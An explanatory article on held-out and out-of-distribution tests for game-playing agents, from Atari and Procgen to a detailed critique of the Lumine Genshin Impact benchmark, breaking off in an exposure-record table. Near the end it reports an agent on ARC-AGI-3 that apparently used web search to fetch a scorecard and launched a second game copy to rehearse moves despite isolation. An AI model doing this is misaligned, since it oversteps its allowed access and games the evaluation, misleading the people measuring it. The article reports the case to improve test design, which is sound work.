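# Designing out-of-distribution tests for game-playing agents: familiar regions, and unseen environments, objects and enemies

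## What a held-out test measures in a game

A held-out test measures how well an agent plays game content that its developers kept out of its training. An agent is a program that observes a game, often as screen images, and chooses actions. In the early research, most agents learned by reinforcement learning. They played a game many times, received a numerical reward for events such as scoring a point, and adjusted their behaviour to collect more of it. Researchers call the resulting rule for choosing actions a policy. The test's designer splits the game's content into a part for training and a part for testing, then compares the agent's scores on the two. The comparison gives some evidence of whether the agent has learned the game or only the part it practised.

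### Why high Atari scores left the question open

For most of the 2010s, the standard test bed was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of dozens of Atari 2600 games. It became well known when Deep Q-Networks (DQN), a method that trains a neural network by reinforcement learning, reached human-level play in many of them. The learning method was general across games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) states the goal that one algorithm, with fixed settings, should learn each game separately. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on one game could not play another well. Within each game, researchers tested the agent on the same content it had trained on.

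The games were also deterministic. Each one began in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same outcome, so a program could score highly by memorising a good sequence of button presses. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) examined a program called the Brute, which records the sequences it has tried and replays the best one, with an occasional random change. In an earlier comparison they cite, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues then added "sticky actions", a 25% chance at every step that the game repeats the previous action instead of using the new one. On Asterix, the Brute's score fell from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's fell only from 3,501 to 3,123.

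Sticky actions can therefore expose an agent that replays a fixed sequence, but they cannot show whether an agent that responds to the screen would cope with a changed game. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) tested whether DQN agents could do so, using the alternative modes that the original programmers built into the cartridges. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and going up while avoiding cars is a sound plan in every mode. A DQN agent trained in the default mode scored 15.8 in a mode with the same images but different traffic, where an agent trained from scratch in that mode scored 29.9. In another mode, with faster and denser traffic, an agent trained in the default mode scored 0.2. This second result is weaker evidence, because agents trained in that mode averaged only 4.8.

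### Contexts and the generalisation gap

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets out the vocabulary that much of this work now uses. It starts from the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of a game for a learning agent. A Markov decision process specifies the game's possible states, the actions open to the agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward, and the states in which play can begin.

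A context is whatever fixes one instance of the game, such as its level, objects, enemies and rules. A contextual Markov decision process is the family of instances, one for each context. The context stays the same during an episode (one attempt from start to finish) but may change between episodes. It can alter the starting position, the reward, how the world responds, and what the agent sees, but not the set of available actions. In some games the context is a seed, a number from which a program generates a level, while in others it is a list of settings that the designer can adjust one by one.

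A split then consists of two sets of contexts, one for training and one for testing. When the agent gets no further training on the test contexts, the test is zero-shot. Writing R for the agent's average score over a set of contexts, Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as

GenGap = R(train) − R(test).

In a hypothetical game, a traveller has to cross hilly country guarded by an enemy, and the score is the percentage of levels in which the traveller gets across. Agent A crosses 90% of its training levels and 60% of the test levels, a gap of 30 points. Agent B crosses 20% of its training levels and 18% of the test levels, a gap of 2 points. A is more than three times as likely as B to cross an unfamiliar level, even though its gap is much larger. B's gap is small because it learned little in training, so its score had little room to fall. An agent that presses buttons at random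 would probably have a gap near zero.

The gap also misleads when the test levels happen to be easier than the training levels, because it shrinks or turns negative without any change in what the agent has learned. If the two sets are identical, as in the standard Atari tests, the gap is zero by construction. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend the test score as the main measure and the gap as a supplement, for instance to choose between two methods with similar test scores, or when users need assurance that performance will not drop far below what they saw in training.

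### Four kinds of new content

The formula doesn't specify how the test contexts differ from the training contexts, which strongly affects what the test measures. Suppose two settings define a level of the imaginary game: the terrain, given as the steepness of the hills, and the type of enemy. A seed then places the rocks and paths. The training levels have wolves on slopes of 0 to 10 degrees and 20 to 30 degrees, but archers only on slopes of 0 to 10 degrees.

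| Kind of test | Example of a test level | What is new to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| New sample from the same range | Wolves on a 7-degree slope, with a new seed | The layout |
| Interpolation | Wolves on a 15-degree slope | A steepness between two familiar bands |
| New combination | Archers on a 25-degree slope | The pairing of a familiar enemy with a familiar slope |
| Extrapolation | Wolves on a 45-degree slope, or giants on a 5-degree slope | A steepness beyond the training limits, or an enemy absent from training |

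Kirk and colleagues use "interpolation" for both of the first two rows. They are kept apart here because drawing new seeds changes much less than removing a whole band of slopes from training. New samples are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same range of situations as the training data. Extrapolation is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning outside that range in some stated respect. The archers on a steep slope are OOD as a combination, though neither the archers nor the slope is OOD alone. Whether the 15-degree slope is OOD is arguable, because it lies within the outer limits of training but in a band that no training level came from. The label "unseen" hides these differences unless the designer says what is unseen about the level. One test can also mix kinds, extrapolating in one setting while staying within the limits of another, as Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) point out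 in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*.

Kirk and colleagues also give a rough order of difficulty. They expect interpolation along a scale, such as steepness, to be easiest. Next come new combinations that involve unordered categories, such as enemy types, then extrapolation along a scale. They expect a category the agent has never met to be hardest. They see no reason to expect an ordinary reinforcement learning policy to extrapolate correctly, since nothing in its training bears on the new value. To succeed, it would need another source of knowledge, such as training on related games or adaptation during play.

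A test's difficulty also depends on which combinations appear in training. In an example from the survey, an agent trains in a simulated world where either friction or gravity varies while the other stays fixed. A test that lowers both at once is a new combination, and it is hard because the agent has never seen the two vary together. In the imaginary game, a few training levels with archers on steeper ground would make the remaining archer combinations easier, even if every test pairing stayed out of training.

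### States the agent could have reached in training

A list of training contexts is not enough to determine what an agent could have experienced. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) call a state reachable if some sequence of actions from one of the training starts has a non-zero probability of leading to it, and unreachable otherwise.

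One experiment used a small grid of four rooms joined by doorways, with 40 training starts. The reachable test set kept the doorways and goal of each training start and changed only the agent's position and direction. An agent that explored enough during training could have already been in those positions. The unreachable test set also moved the doorways into arrangements absent from training, which no action in the game can produce. Agents that explored more during training did better on both test sets than agents that explored less, although their training scores hardly differed.

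The two results need different explanations. An agent that had memorised the right action in every reachable state would get a perfect score on those states, and Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), in *Explore-Go*, concede that "generalisation" may be the wrong word for this. For unreachable states, they suggest that exploration weakens accidental correlations in the training data. In their illustration, four training tasks differ in background colour and starting position. Along the best route in each task, the colour perfectly predicts the correct move, so an agent that sees little beyond that route can learn to follow the colour, and it fails when a new colour appears. An agent that also explored the rest of each task saw every colour paired with different correct moves, and it generalised to new colours.

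A place the agent could not have reached during training can still be in-distribution. For example, a new maze may be impossible to enter from any training maze but come from the same generator with the same settings. Giving a place a new name on the map also doesn't make it unreachable. If the training levels all lie on one continuous map and the "unseen" valley is next to them, the agent could have walked into it during training.

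### Sonic, CoinRun and Procgen

Held-out levels became a normal part of this research between 2018 and 2020, largely through three benchmarks from OpenAI. In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) complained that the field tended to "train on the test set". They held out 11 of 58 levels from three Sonic the Hedgehog games. The levels, called acts, are grouped into zones. The researchers randomly chose zones with more than one act and held out one act from each. Acts in a zone tend to share textures and objects, so the test levels mostly had familiar textures and objects in new layouts. The researchers also left out boss fights because these differ so much from the rest of the game.

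The Sonic test let an agent learn on each test level for 1 million time steps, about 18.5 hours of game time, so it was not zero-shot. The agent's score was its average over that period, and the maximum was between 9,000 and 10,000. The best method, which trained on all the training levels and then continued on each test level, scored 3,128. The same algorithm scored 1,489 without the earlier training, so that training helped. But a different algorithm with no earlier training scored 2,749. Four human players, who practiced on the training levels for two hours and then played each test level for an hour, averaged 7,438.

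One difficulty was the small number of levels. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), by Justesen and colleagues, shows this in a simple version of the game Zelda. Agents trained on a single level came close to the maximum score on that level but often did worse than a random policy on test levels. Training on four levels helped only marginally.

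Procedural generation, in which a program builds levels from seeds, removes the shortage. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used it to make CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left, dies on touching an obstacle, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right (a later variant moves the coin). The researchers trained each agent for 256 million time steps, on a set of 100 to 16,000 levels or on an unlimited supply, then tested it without further training on new levels from the same generator. The scores below, on a scale of 0 to 100, are averages over five runs with two sizes of neural network.

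| Training levels | Smaller network: train / test | Gap | Larger network: train / test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 / 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 / 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 / 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 / 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 / 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 / 98.3 | −0.2 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks had almost perfect training scores but failed on about a third of the new levels. The gap between training and test scores had nearly closed by 4,000 levels for the larger network and by about 16,000 for the smaller one. For the smaller network, around a third of the narrowing came from a fall in the training score, which is another reason to report both scores. The number of training levels needed also depends on the game. In a maze game from the same paper, the gap was still almost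 12 points at 16,000 levels and closed only at 128,000.

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the method to Procgen, a suite of 16 generated games. Training sets ran from 100 to 100,000 levels, and agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. Because experiments of that size take a lot of computation, they recommended a standard test with 500 training levels, near the point where generalisation begins to appear. In some of the games, the gap at 500 levels was small only because the agents also did badly in training, as with Agent B above.

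In an experiment that bears directly on the Atari results, they also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, in which an agent had to complete each level to reach the next, roughly as in an Atari game. In most of the games, the agents became competent over the first several levels. When the levels were then put in random order, performance collapsed, and they concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

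CoinRun and Procgen test only the first of the four kinds in the table, new samples from the same range. A closed gap at 10,000 levels is good evidence against memorisation of particular levels, but it does not show how an agent would handle steeper hills or new enemies. Kirk and colleagues see this as a general limit of benchmarks in which the designer controls only the seed. The designer can vary the number of training levels but cannot hold out a particular enemy or pairing without modifying the generator. They recommend combining generated layouts, for variety, with adjustable settings for the features under test.

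### Agents built on pretrained models

Many newer agents start from a base model, a general language or vision-language model already trained on large amounts of other data. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that researchers may reuse from game to game: the learning algorithm, as in the Atari research; the trained network; or a base model that adapts during the test using demonstrations, written rules or exploration. Each kind of reuse supports a different claim about generality.

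Designers have accordingly gone from holding out levels to holding out quests, game modes and whole games. An agent called Gamer, trained partly on the role-playing game Honkai: Star Rail, was tested on two held-out quests. After reinforcement learning, its success rate at the quests' milestones rose from 34% to 80% on one and from 48% to 84% on the other. Luo and colleagues class these quests as new tasks in a familiar game. ARC-AGI-3 instead puts models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 into unfamiliar interactive games without written instructions, so they have to discover the rules and the goal by playing.

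An agent can succeed on a new game by using what it learned earlier. Luo and colleagues describe a study of 120 pretraining set-ups in which skill with the interface carried over to many games, while knowledge of particular worlds helped only in those worlds and related ones. It has also become harder to say what the training set contains, because the base model may have been trained on the held-out content before the game developers began their own training.

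## A worked case: simple, hard and unseen tasks in Genshin Impact

A team led by the Chinese technology company ByteDance presented the agent Lumine in November 2025. They trained a small vision-language model on recordings of people playing one region of the video game Genshin Impact, then tested it inside and outside that region. In *Lumine*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) sort their short test tasks into simple, hard and unseen tiers. They also had the agent play long stretches of the game's story, first in the familiar region and then in the next one, before testing it in other games. The paper gives enough detail to show where the tiers differ in more than familiarity.

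Genshin Impact is an online role-playing game in which a traveller crosses a large three-dimensional world in search of a lost sibling. The player controls a small party of characters, each with an elemental power such as ice or fire, and switches between them. Players spend much of the game climbing, gliding, fighting, solving puzzles and talking to non-player characters (NPCs), whom the game controls. The story starts in Mondstadt, one of the world's several nations, and later moves to Liyue and Inazuma.

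### What Lumine learned from

Lumine is built on Qwen2-VL-7B-Base, a model with 7 billion parameters. The agent receives a screenshot five times a second and outputs mouse movements and key presses for the next fifth of a second. It has no access to the game's internal state. Unlike the agents in the Atari and CoinRun experiments, it learned by imitation, without reward. It was trained to predict what a human player did next, given a screenshot from a recording.

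Seventy people made the 2,424 hours of recordings between March and May 2025. Each began with a new account, completed Mondstadt's main storyline and explored more than 80% of the map in each part of Mondstadt, using only the four characters that the game provides. They were told to stay inside Mondstadt. Players can travel overland from Mondstadt to Liyue, so keeping Liyue out of the training data depended on the recorders following that instruction. Lumine learned only from these recordings, so it could not have entered Liyue on its own during training.

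Training had three stages. The first used 1,731 hours of the recordings, after the developers had removed most of the idle time and camera jitter. The second used 200 hours of play with written instructions attached, and produced Lumine-Instruct, which carries out short instructions. For the third, experienced players went through 27 recordings of the first act of the story, about 15 hours of play, and wrote down in the first person what the player was probably thinking at each decision. This stage produced Lumine-Thinking, which also generates short passages of reasoning about what has happened and what to do next, and can play for hours without help.

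Each model has one version that uses only the current screenshot and another that also keeps recent screenshots and actions. The comparison between the simple and unseen tiers uses the single-screenshot version of Lumine-Instruct. The best storyline results come from Lumine-Thinking with up to 20 recent screenshots, which cover four seconds of play. Because these are different agents, a success in the story cannot simply be added to the benchmark scores.

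"Unseen" in this benchmark means absent from the gameplay recordings, but the model was also trained on other material. In the first two stages, the developers mixed in general image and text data from the web, about a fifth of the total, to preserve what the base model already knew. Tan and colleagues do not say whether this data, or the base model's own training data, contained pictures of Liyue or guides to it, though they mention that the game's players publish many guides and walkthroughs.

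### The task categories and the tier rules

The benchmark has four categories of task. In collection tasks, the agent picks up an item, such as a fruit, a plant, a treasure chest or one of the floating orbs called Oculi. In combat tasks, it must defeat a group of enemies and then open the chest they were guarding. In NPC interaction tasks, it must find a particular character and start a conversation. Puzzle tasks include lighting torches, activating a monument with the matching elemental power, and finishing a challenge within a time limit.

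Simple tasks usually take less than 10 seconds, though fights can last two minutes. The target stays in view and on the ground, and the agent needs only basic movement and interaction. Hard tasks add distracting objects, temporarily hidden targets, climbing or gliding, or stronger "elite" enemies. Both tiers are set in Mondstadt, and Tan and colleagues treat them as in-distribution. They treat the unseen tier as out-of-distribution. It is set in new regions such as Liyue and Inazuma, with objects, characters or enemies that do not appear in the recordings.

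The unseen tier has no puzzles, because puzzles often depend on mechanisms specific to one region. This is a fair reason, since an agent may have no way of working out what a mechanism does if it has never met it. But of the four categories, puzzles showed the largest drop from the simple to the hard tier of familiar tasks. Without them, the unseen tier's results don't show whether Lumine can work out an unfamiliar mechanism.

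Every task starts from a fixed location with a written instruction. The agent normally attempts each task five times, and people judge whether it succeeded.

### Counting the tasks

An appendix to the paper lists the number of tasks in each category and tier.

| Category | Simple | Hard | Unseen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 21 | 10 | 31 | 62 |
| Combat | 8 | 6 | 7 | 21 |
| NPC interaction | 7 | 6 | 8 | 21 |
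| Puzzle | 9 | 14 | 0 | 23 |
| Total | 45 | 36 | 46 | 127 |

The total is 127, but Tan and colleagues give the size of the benchmark as 141, both in the main text and in the same appendix. As of January 2026, they had posted no revised version that might explain the difference. The difference of 14 equals the number of hard puzzles, so someone may have counted those twice, although the paper doesn't confirm this. The discrepancy doesn't change any reported success rate, but a reviewer recomputing an average over all the tasks wouldn't know which total to use.

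The table also shows that the tiers contain different mixes of tasks. Collection makes up 67% of the unseen tasks (31 of 46) but 47% of the simple ones (21 of 45). Puzzles make up 20% of the simple tier and 39% of the hard tier, and the unseen tier has none. A tier's average therefore depends partly on its mix of tasks.

Suppose unfamiliar content makes no difference to an agent, and in every tier it succeeds in 90% of collection and NPC tasks, 60% of fights and 50% of puzzles. Its average would still be 77% on the simple tier, 69% on the hard tier and 85% on the unseen tier, so it would seem to play better in places it had never seen. Most of this false advantage over the simple tier comes from the puzzles, and the simple average rises to 83% without them. Comparing the tiers one category at a time removes the rest.

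Tan and colleagues do compare the unseen and simple tiers by category, so this problem does not affect their main result on unseen tasks. But in another experiment they pooled the tiers, tracking success on the whole benchmark as two models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained on more and more gameplay. After about 1,200 hours, the smaller model's success on the benchmark began to fall, even as it kept getting better at predicting the recorded players' actions. The pooled score does not show whether the fall came first in Liyue and Inazuma, as one might expect if the model was memorising Mondstadt, or in all the tiers together.

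Another experiment compared the single-screenshot agent with one that keeps ten recent frames. The agent with the longer history did clearly better in collection and puzzles. Its advantage in puzzles must come from familiar content, because none of the puzzles are unseen. Half of the collection tasks are unseen, so its advantage in collection could come from familiar or unseen tasks.

Tan and colleagues also used the pooled benchmark to choose two of the agent's settings. They report results for the number of passes through the training data that scored best on it, and they chose the ten-frame history the same way. The model never trained on the unseen tasks, but the scores used for both choices included them. The effect is probably small because there were so few options, and a separate set of tasks for making these choices would have avoided it.

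### Results by category

On the simple tier, Lumine-Instruct succeeded more than 80% of the time in every category. Its overall success rate was 61% higher, in relative terms, than that of the model from the first training stage, and its combat success rate was twice as high. The earlier model often won a fight and then walked on without opening the chest. Tan and colleagues describe the changes in the other two tiers mostly in words.

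| Category | Simple | Hard, compared with simple | Unseen, compared with simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Above 80% | Lower | Moderately lower |
| Combat | Above 80% | Lower | Lower |
| NPC interaction | Above 80% | About the same | About the same |
| Puzzle | Above 80% | Largest fall | No tasks |

The NPC result is easy to explain, because Genshin Impact displays each character's name above their head and most of the instructions give the name, as in "Talk to NPC Chen the Sharp". An agent that can read the label and walk up to it can find an unfamiliar character in Liyue the same way it would in Mondstadt. Long experience of Mondstadt was evidently not needed for these tasks. Tan and colleagues trained a version on the instruction data alone, without the first stage's long recordings, and it did slightly better at NPC tasks than the full agent. They suggest that the full agent had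 learned from the recordings to walk past NPCs without stopping, as players often do.

An unfamiliar plant's name, by contrast, appears only when the character is close, so an agent told to collect a Silk Flower, without knowing what one looks like, has to walk up to each likely plant in turn. This is a harder test of new content because the agent has to recognise something by its appearance. The instruction can still make the task easier. One of the benchmark's instructions asks for "the white plant, the Qingxin, on the mountaintop ahead", which gives the agent a colour and a place to look.

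Tan and colleagues gave the agent the same tasks with general and detailed instructions, and found that wording can greatly affect success. When told to collect an Oculus floating in the air, the agent succeeded in 20% of attempts. It succeeded every time when told to climb the stone pillar on the right and then collect the orb to the left. For iron ore, success rose from 40% to 100% when the agent was told to hit the rock and pick up what fell. Success on a harder task, which required freezing a path across water, rose only from 0% to 20%. These tasks used familiar content, and some of the detailed wordings also appear in the benchmark's task list. A designer who describes new objects more fully than familiar ones will make them seem easier to recognise than they are, while describing them less fully could make them seem harder.

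Tan and colleagues attribute the fall in combat to attack patterns and mechanics that the agent had not met. The explanation is plausible, but there were only seven unseen combat tasks, so a single enemy group that always defeated the agent would lower the category's score by 14 points. Lumine also had serious trouble with some familiar types of fight. In the hard tier, it never won a fight on high ground against the Eye of the Storm, a flying enemy that lands only briefly. It correctly switched to its archer but aimed too slowly at the moving target and dodged too late. If an unseen enemy flies or moves quickly, the agent could lose for the same reasons, even if it understood the enemy.

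An analysis of errors could help separate these causes. Tan and colleagues did one and found that nearly half of all failures came from misunderstanding what was on the screen, often because the agent overlooked a small item that blended into the scenery, then turned away and lost sight of it. But they counted errors over the whole benchmark, so the analysis does not show whether the agent overlooked unfamiliar plants more often than familiar ones.

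### What else changes between the tiers

The party also differs between regions. In Mondstadt the four characters are at level 20 with default weapons, and the World Level, which controls enemy strength, is 1. In Liyue and Inazuma the same characters are at level 40, with equipment that matches a player's normal progress. Tan and colleagues do not state the World Level for these two regions. Some adjustment was sensible, because a level-20 party might lose to later enemies however well the agent played. But it means that a fight in the unseen tier differs from a simple one in the enemies' behaviour and strength and in the party's strength. The fall in the combat score therefore understates the effect of unfamiliarity if the stronger party more than made up for the stronger enemies, and overstates it if the party did not fully make up for them.

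Some of the fall in collection may also come from climbing. Tan and colleagues compare the unseen results only with the simple tier, whose targets are on the ground and in plain view. But the tasks in the later regions include the Qingxin on its mountaintop and an Electroculus, a purple orb, above a stone pillar. Judging by their wording, both tasks involve height, one of the features that define the hard tier. Liyue is also more mountainous than Mondstadt, as Tan and colleagues note when discussing the story, so even walking to a plant on the ground may be harder there.

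The region and its contents also change together. An unseen task may put a new plant in a new landscape, so if the agent fails, a designer can't tell which of the two caused the failure. To find out, the designer would need some tasks with familiar plants in Liyue and others with unfamiliar plants on terrain like Mondstadt's.

The benchmark almost included a rough check on task difficulty. Tan and colleagues also tested five general models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading models in autumn 2025. The models played through a harness called Cradle, which let them call ready-made functions such as turning and attacking, and paused the game while they generated a reply. All five did much worse than Lumine, but the published comparison covers only the simple tier. None of them had Lumine's training in Mondstadt, so if they had also played the unseen tier, a fall in their scores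 similar to Lumine's would have suggested that its tasks were harder for everyone. An agent trained on both Liyue and Mondstadt would have given an even better measure of difficulty.

### The storyline as a ladder of exposure

For the long tests, Tan and colleagues told Lumine-Thinking to complete the main storyline and let it play in real time. Each successive test includes less of what the agent had met in training.

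| Test | In the gameplay recordings? | In the written-reasoning data? | Lumine's result | Average for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mondstadt, Act I | Yes | Yes | 56 minutes | Experts 53 minutes, newcomers 78 minutes |
| Mondstadt, Acts II and III | Yes | No | 4.7 hours | Experts 3.6 hours |
| Liyue, opening missions | No | No | Finished, after about two hours of aimless wandering | None given |
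| Wuthering Waves, first two missions | No | No | 107 minutes | Newcomers 101 minutes |
| Honkai: Star Rail, first chapter and a little beyond | No | No | 7 hours | Newcomers 4.7 hours |
| Black Myth: Wukong | No | No | Could not complete longer tasks | None given |

Act I was the most familiar test, though it began with a new account. Tan and colleagues divided it into five parts and ran each three times. Lumine-Thinking completed 14 of the 15 runs. In the other, it fell from a platform on the way to a building and roamed the city until time ran out. Lumine-Instruct, which lacked the third stage of training, completed 10 of 15 and often lost track of its goal when it passed an enemy or a puzzle. Lumine-Thinking took 56 minutes for the whole act, which is close to the pace of the people it had imitated, since they had to finish the act within an hour to join the recording team.

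Acts II and III are a less obvious case, because the agent had trained on recordings of them but not on written examples of a player's reasoning there. The places, enemies and events were therefore not new to it. Lumine completed both acts but took 31% longer than the experts. Some of the extra time can be traced to the reasoning data, which covered only the first hour of the game, when players seldom use fast travel or restore their characters' health. Lumine hardly ever did either in the later acts, and it walked long distances that an expert would have skipped. It did carry over some knowledge from Act I, which has a floating stone platform that moves back and forth. When Lumine met a similar platform in a dungeon with a different layout and background, it reasoned correctly that it should wait for the platform to arrive. Its reasoning was less reliable about mechanisms that had no similar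 precedent, such as a wall of wind.

Acts II and III thus test whether reasoning learned in one part of the story works in another. The agent already knows the game content but has no reasoning data for these acts, so they are neither wholly unseen nor fully in-distribution. For the test, Tan and colleagues prepared an account with a high enough rank to unlock every quest, whereas the people who made the recordings started from new accounts and took about 15 hours over the same two acts.

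Liyue is the first step with no gameplay recordings. Lumine travelled there from Mondstadt, avoided the city's guards and found a character hidden on an upper floor. Tan and colleagues judge that it was as efficient in this first hour as on familiar content, but they give no human times to support the comparison. Lumine then made a long journey over mountains and rivers to the home of an Adeptus, one of the region's immortal beings. On the way to a second Adeptus, it accidentally switched off quest tracking, which shows where to go with a golden marker on the screen. It tried to switch tracking back on but moved the mouse while clicking, so the game registered a drag. Lumine treated the quest as active, closed the menu and wandered the map for about two hours before it reopened the menu, restored the marker and completed the mission.

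The two lost hours began with a mistake in a menu that is also available in Mondstadt, so they are poor evidence that Liyue itself was too hard for the agent. They are better evidence of how it navigated. Lumine used the minimap unreliably and depended heavily on the golden marker in both regions. The marker helps with unfamiliar places much as a floating name helps with unfamiliar characters. Lumine could follow it across a region it had never seen, although steep ground still took skill, but the agent got lost when there was no marker. A navigation test with the marker switched off would have measured something different, and Lumine would probably have done much worse.

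### Other games, and which people to compare with

Wuthering Waves is an open-world action game with controls and combat much like Genshin Impact's. It came out after the knowledge cutoff of Lumine's base model, so the base model probably knew nothing about it. Tan and colleagues don't say the same of Liyue or Honkai: Star Rail. The ladder is therefore based on what was in Lumine's own training, and the base model may have known less about Wuthering Waves than about Liyue, which is higher on the ladder.

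Lumine began Wuthering Waves with a new account, no further training and the same prompt as before. It followed the game's guidance, won its fights and completed the first two missions in 107 minutes. Its mistakes show that it was relying on Genshin Impact. It called the new game's monsters by the name of a Genshin enemy, and it called a girl dressed in red Amber, after one of the four Mondstadt characters. It sometimes misread the on-screen prompt to press F as E, so it used a skill instead of interacting with an object, which could stop its progress.

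Honkai: Star Rail differs more from Genshin Impact, because its characters cannot jump and they fight by taking turns. Lumine kept trying to jump across gaps towards a quest marker and ran into invisible walls. Both games use Q, E and the number keys for combat, though for different actions, so Lumine pressed enough useful keys to keep most fights going. However, it did not account for skills that required choosing a target. After several defeats by the final boss, it lowered the game's difficulty setting and barely won. This is a legitimate way to finish the chapter, but a test designer would have to decide in advance whether to allow it and whether the human players have the same option.

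In Black Myth: Wukong, a game with realistic graphics and demanding combat, Lumine showed only basic competence. When the health bar and other indicators disappeared during exploration, it mistook the gameplay for a cutscene and waited for it to end.

Tan and colleagues describe Lumine's play in Wuthering Waves as having "in-domain-level efficiency", meaning that it was about as efficient as in Act I. Lumine took 6% longer than the human average in both, but the two averages come from players with different levels of experience. The Act I players were experts who knew Genshin Impact well and had played the same act within the previous week, while the Wuthering Waves players had never played that game. Compared with newcomers in both games, Lumine was 28% faster in Act I and 6% slower in Wuthering Waves.

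Experts are a fair comparison for Lumine in Act I, which it had practised, and newcomers are a fair comparison in Wuthering Waves, which was new to it. Each figure is informative alone, but together they cannot show that efficiency stayed the same, because the second uses a lower human standard. No experts were timed in Wuthering Waves. If they had been faster than newcomers by the same proportion as in Act I, they would have needed about 69 minutes, and Lumine would have been 56% slower.

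The human averages are also uncertain. Tan and colleagues caution that the average in the cross-game tests comes from only five people, all experienced gamers. Some skipped the dialogue while others read it all, and some stopped to look for treasure. With so few players and such different habits, a six-minute difference between Lumine and the average means little. Lumine's completion of the missions is stronger evidence that its skills transfer. After training in one region of one game, it played another for well over an hour and reached its goals, so at least some of what it had learned about moving, fighting and using menus was not specific to Mondstadt.

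In December 2026, *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) described a successor trained on more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games. The agent completed the Mondstadt storyline from a new account in 14.3 hours. The first Lumine's times for the three acts total only about 5.6 hours, but this doesn't show that the newer agent is slower, because the first Lumine used the prepared account for Acts II and III. The people who made the first Lumine's training recordings needed about 16 hours from the beginning.

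Lumine 2 also completed the main storyline of Phantom Liberty, a Cyberpunk 2077 expansion that was absent from its training. If the main game was among the 134 games it trained on, this test resembles the one in Liyue, with a new story and new places under mostly familiar rules. However, Lumine 2 finished a whole storyline, while the first Lumine played only the opening missions in Liyue. Zou counts Honkai: Star Rail as an unseen game, as in 2025, but Lumine 2 has probably trained on turn-based combat in other games, which the first Lumine's gameplay training did not include.

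## Recording what the agent has already seen

A game that is missing from an agent's gameplay recordings, as Honkai: Star Rail was from Lumine's, may still be in the training data of the agent's base model. Exposure means everything about the test content that reached the agent or its builders before the test, through any stage of training or development. A designer can seldom prove that there was no exposure, but can record, for each possible route, what is known, how it was checked, and what remains unknown.

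How closely the earlier exposure matched the test also matters. An agent may have seen the exact test level, one of its enemies in another level, or only other games in the same format. Each kind of exposure helps the agent somewhat, and finding each one requires a different search.

### The routes of exposure

Pretraining of the base model is usually the largest source of prior exposure and the hardest to check. The data often includes much of the public web, which for a popular game can mean wikis that describe every enemy's attacks, walkthroughs of each quest, and images or videos of people playing. There is plenty of all this material for Minecraft, which Google DeepMind used as an unseen game for its agent SIMA 2. Reading about a game won't teach an agent to aim or climb, but it may teach it what a plant looks like or which weapon hurts an enemy, and the agent is often supposed to lack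 this knowledge on an unseen task. Developers often keep the pretraining data private even when they release a model's weights, so only they can search it.

Gameplay data is easier to check because the agent's own developers collected it. They can compare the recorded map positions with the held-out region, or search the screenshots for the names of held-out places and characters. Such checks are stronger evidence than an instruction to the players, such as Lumine's rule about staying in Mondstadt, because held-out content can appear in menus, cutscenes and loading screens even when players follow the rule.

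The text in instruction and reasoning data can expose the agent to held-out content. Its writers may know the whole game, and an experienced player explaining a fight might compare the enemy with one from a later region. If another model generates the text, it also draws on that model's knowledge.

In reinforcement learning, the record has to cover the levels where the agent practised and the places it could have reached from them. For language models, it should also cover practice on tasks that imitate the test. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a loop in which a model generates new tasks in a benchmark's style, solves them, checks the answers with a program, and trains on the reasoning behind the correct ones. The loop can produce millions of tasks, which can make the test familiar even if none of them matches a test task.

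Prompts can describe the test content directly, and an agent with access to files or the internet can look things up during the test. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) reports that an agent appears to have done this on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. The agent was a language model that could write and run code. Rodionov had isolated it in a container and left the names of the game and the benchmark out of its prompt, but some files still contained the word "ARC", the list of running processes showed the game's identifier, and web search was switched on. In a run on the game DC22, the agent appears to have downloaded a published scorecard or similar material. In another run, it appears to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try out moves without affecting its score. Simpler versions of the agent,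 with fewer constraints on their behaviour, were more likely to do such things. Rodionov discarded the results from this set-up.

Lastly, developers who know the test games can build that knowledge into the harness without changing the model's weights, for example by adding a tool that suits one kind of puzzle. Lumine's developers did a milder version of this when they chose settings by their scores on the test tasks. Rodionov developed an agent mostly on a single public game, LS20. With GPT-5.5 as its base model, the finished agent scored 57% on LS20 and averaged 58% over all 25 public games, which gives no obvious sign that the work favoured LS20. This evidence is weak because each score comes from one attempt and scores varied widely between attempts.

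### A record for each test item

The table below shows a record for a single test item, filled in for one of Lumine's unseen tasks. The task is to collect a Qingxin, a white plant that grows in Liyue.

| Route | Who can answer | Entry for the Qingxin task |
|---|---|---|
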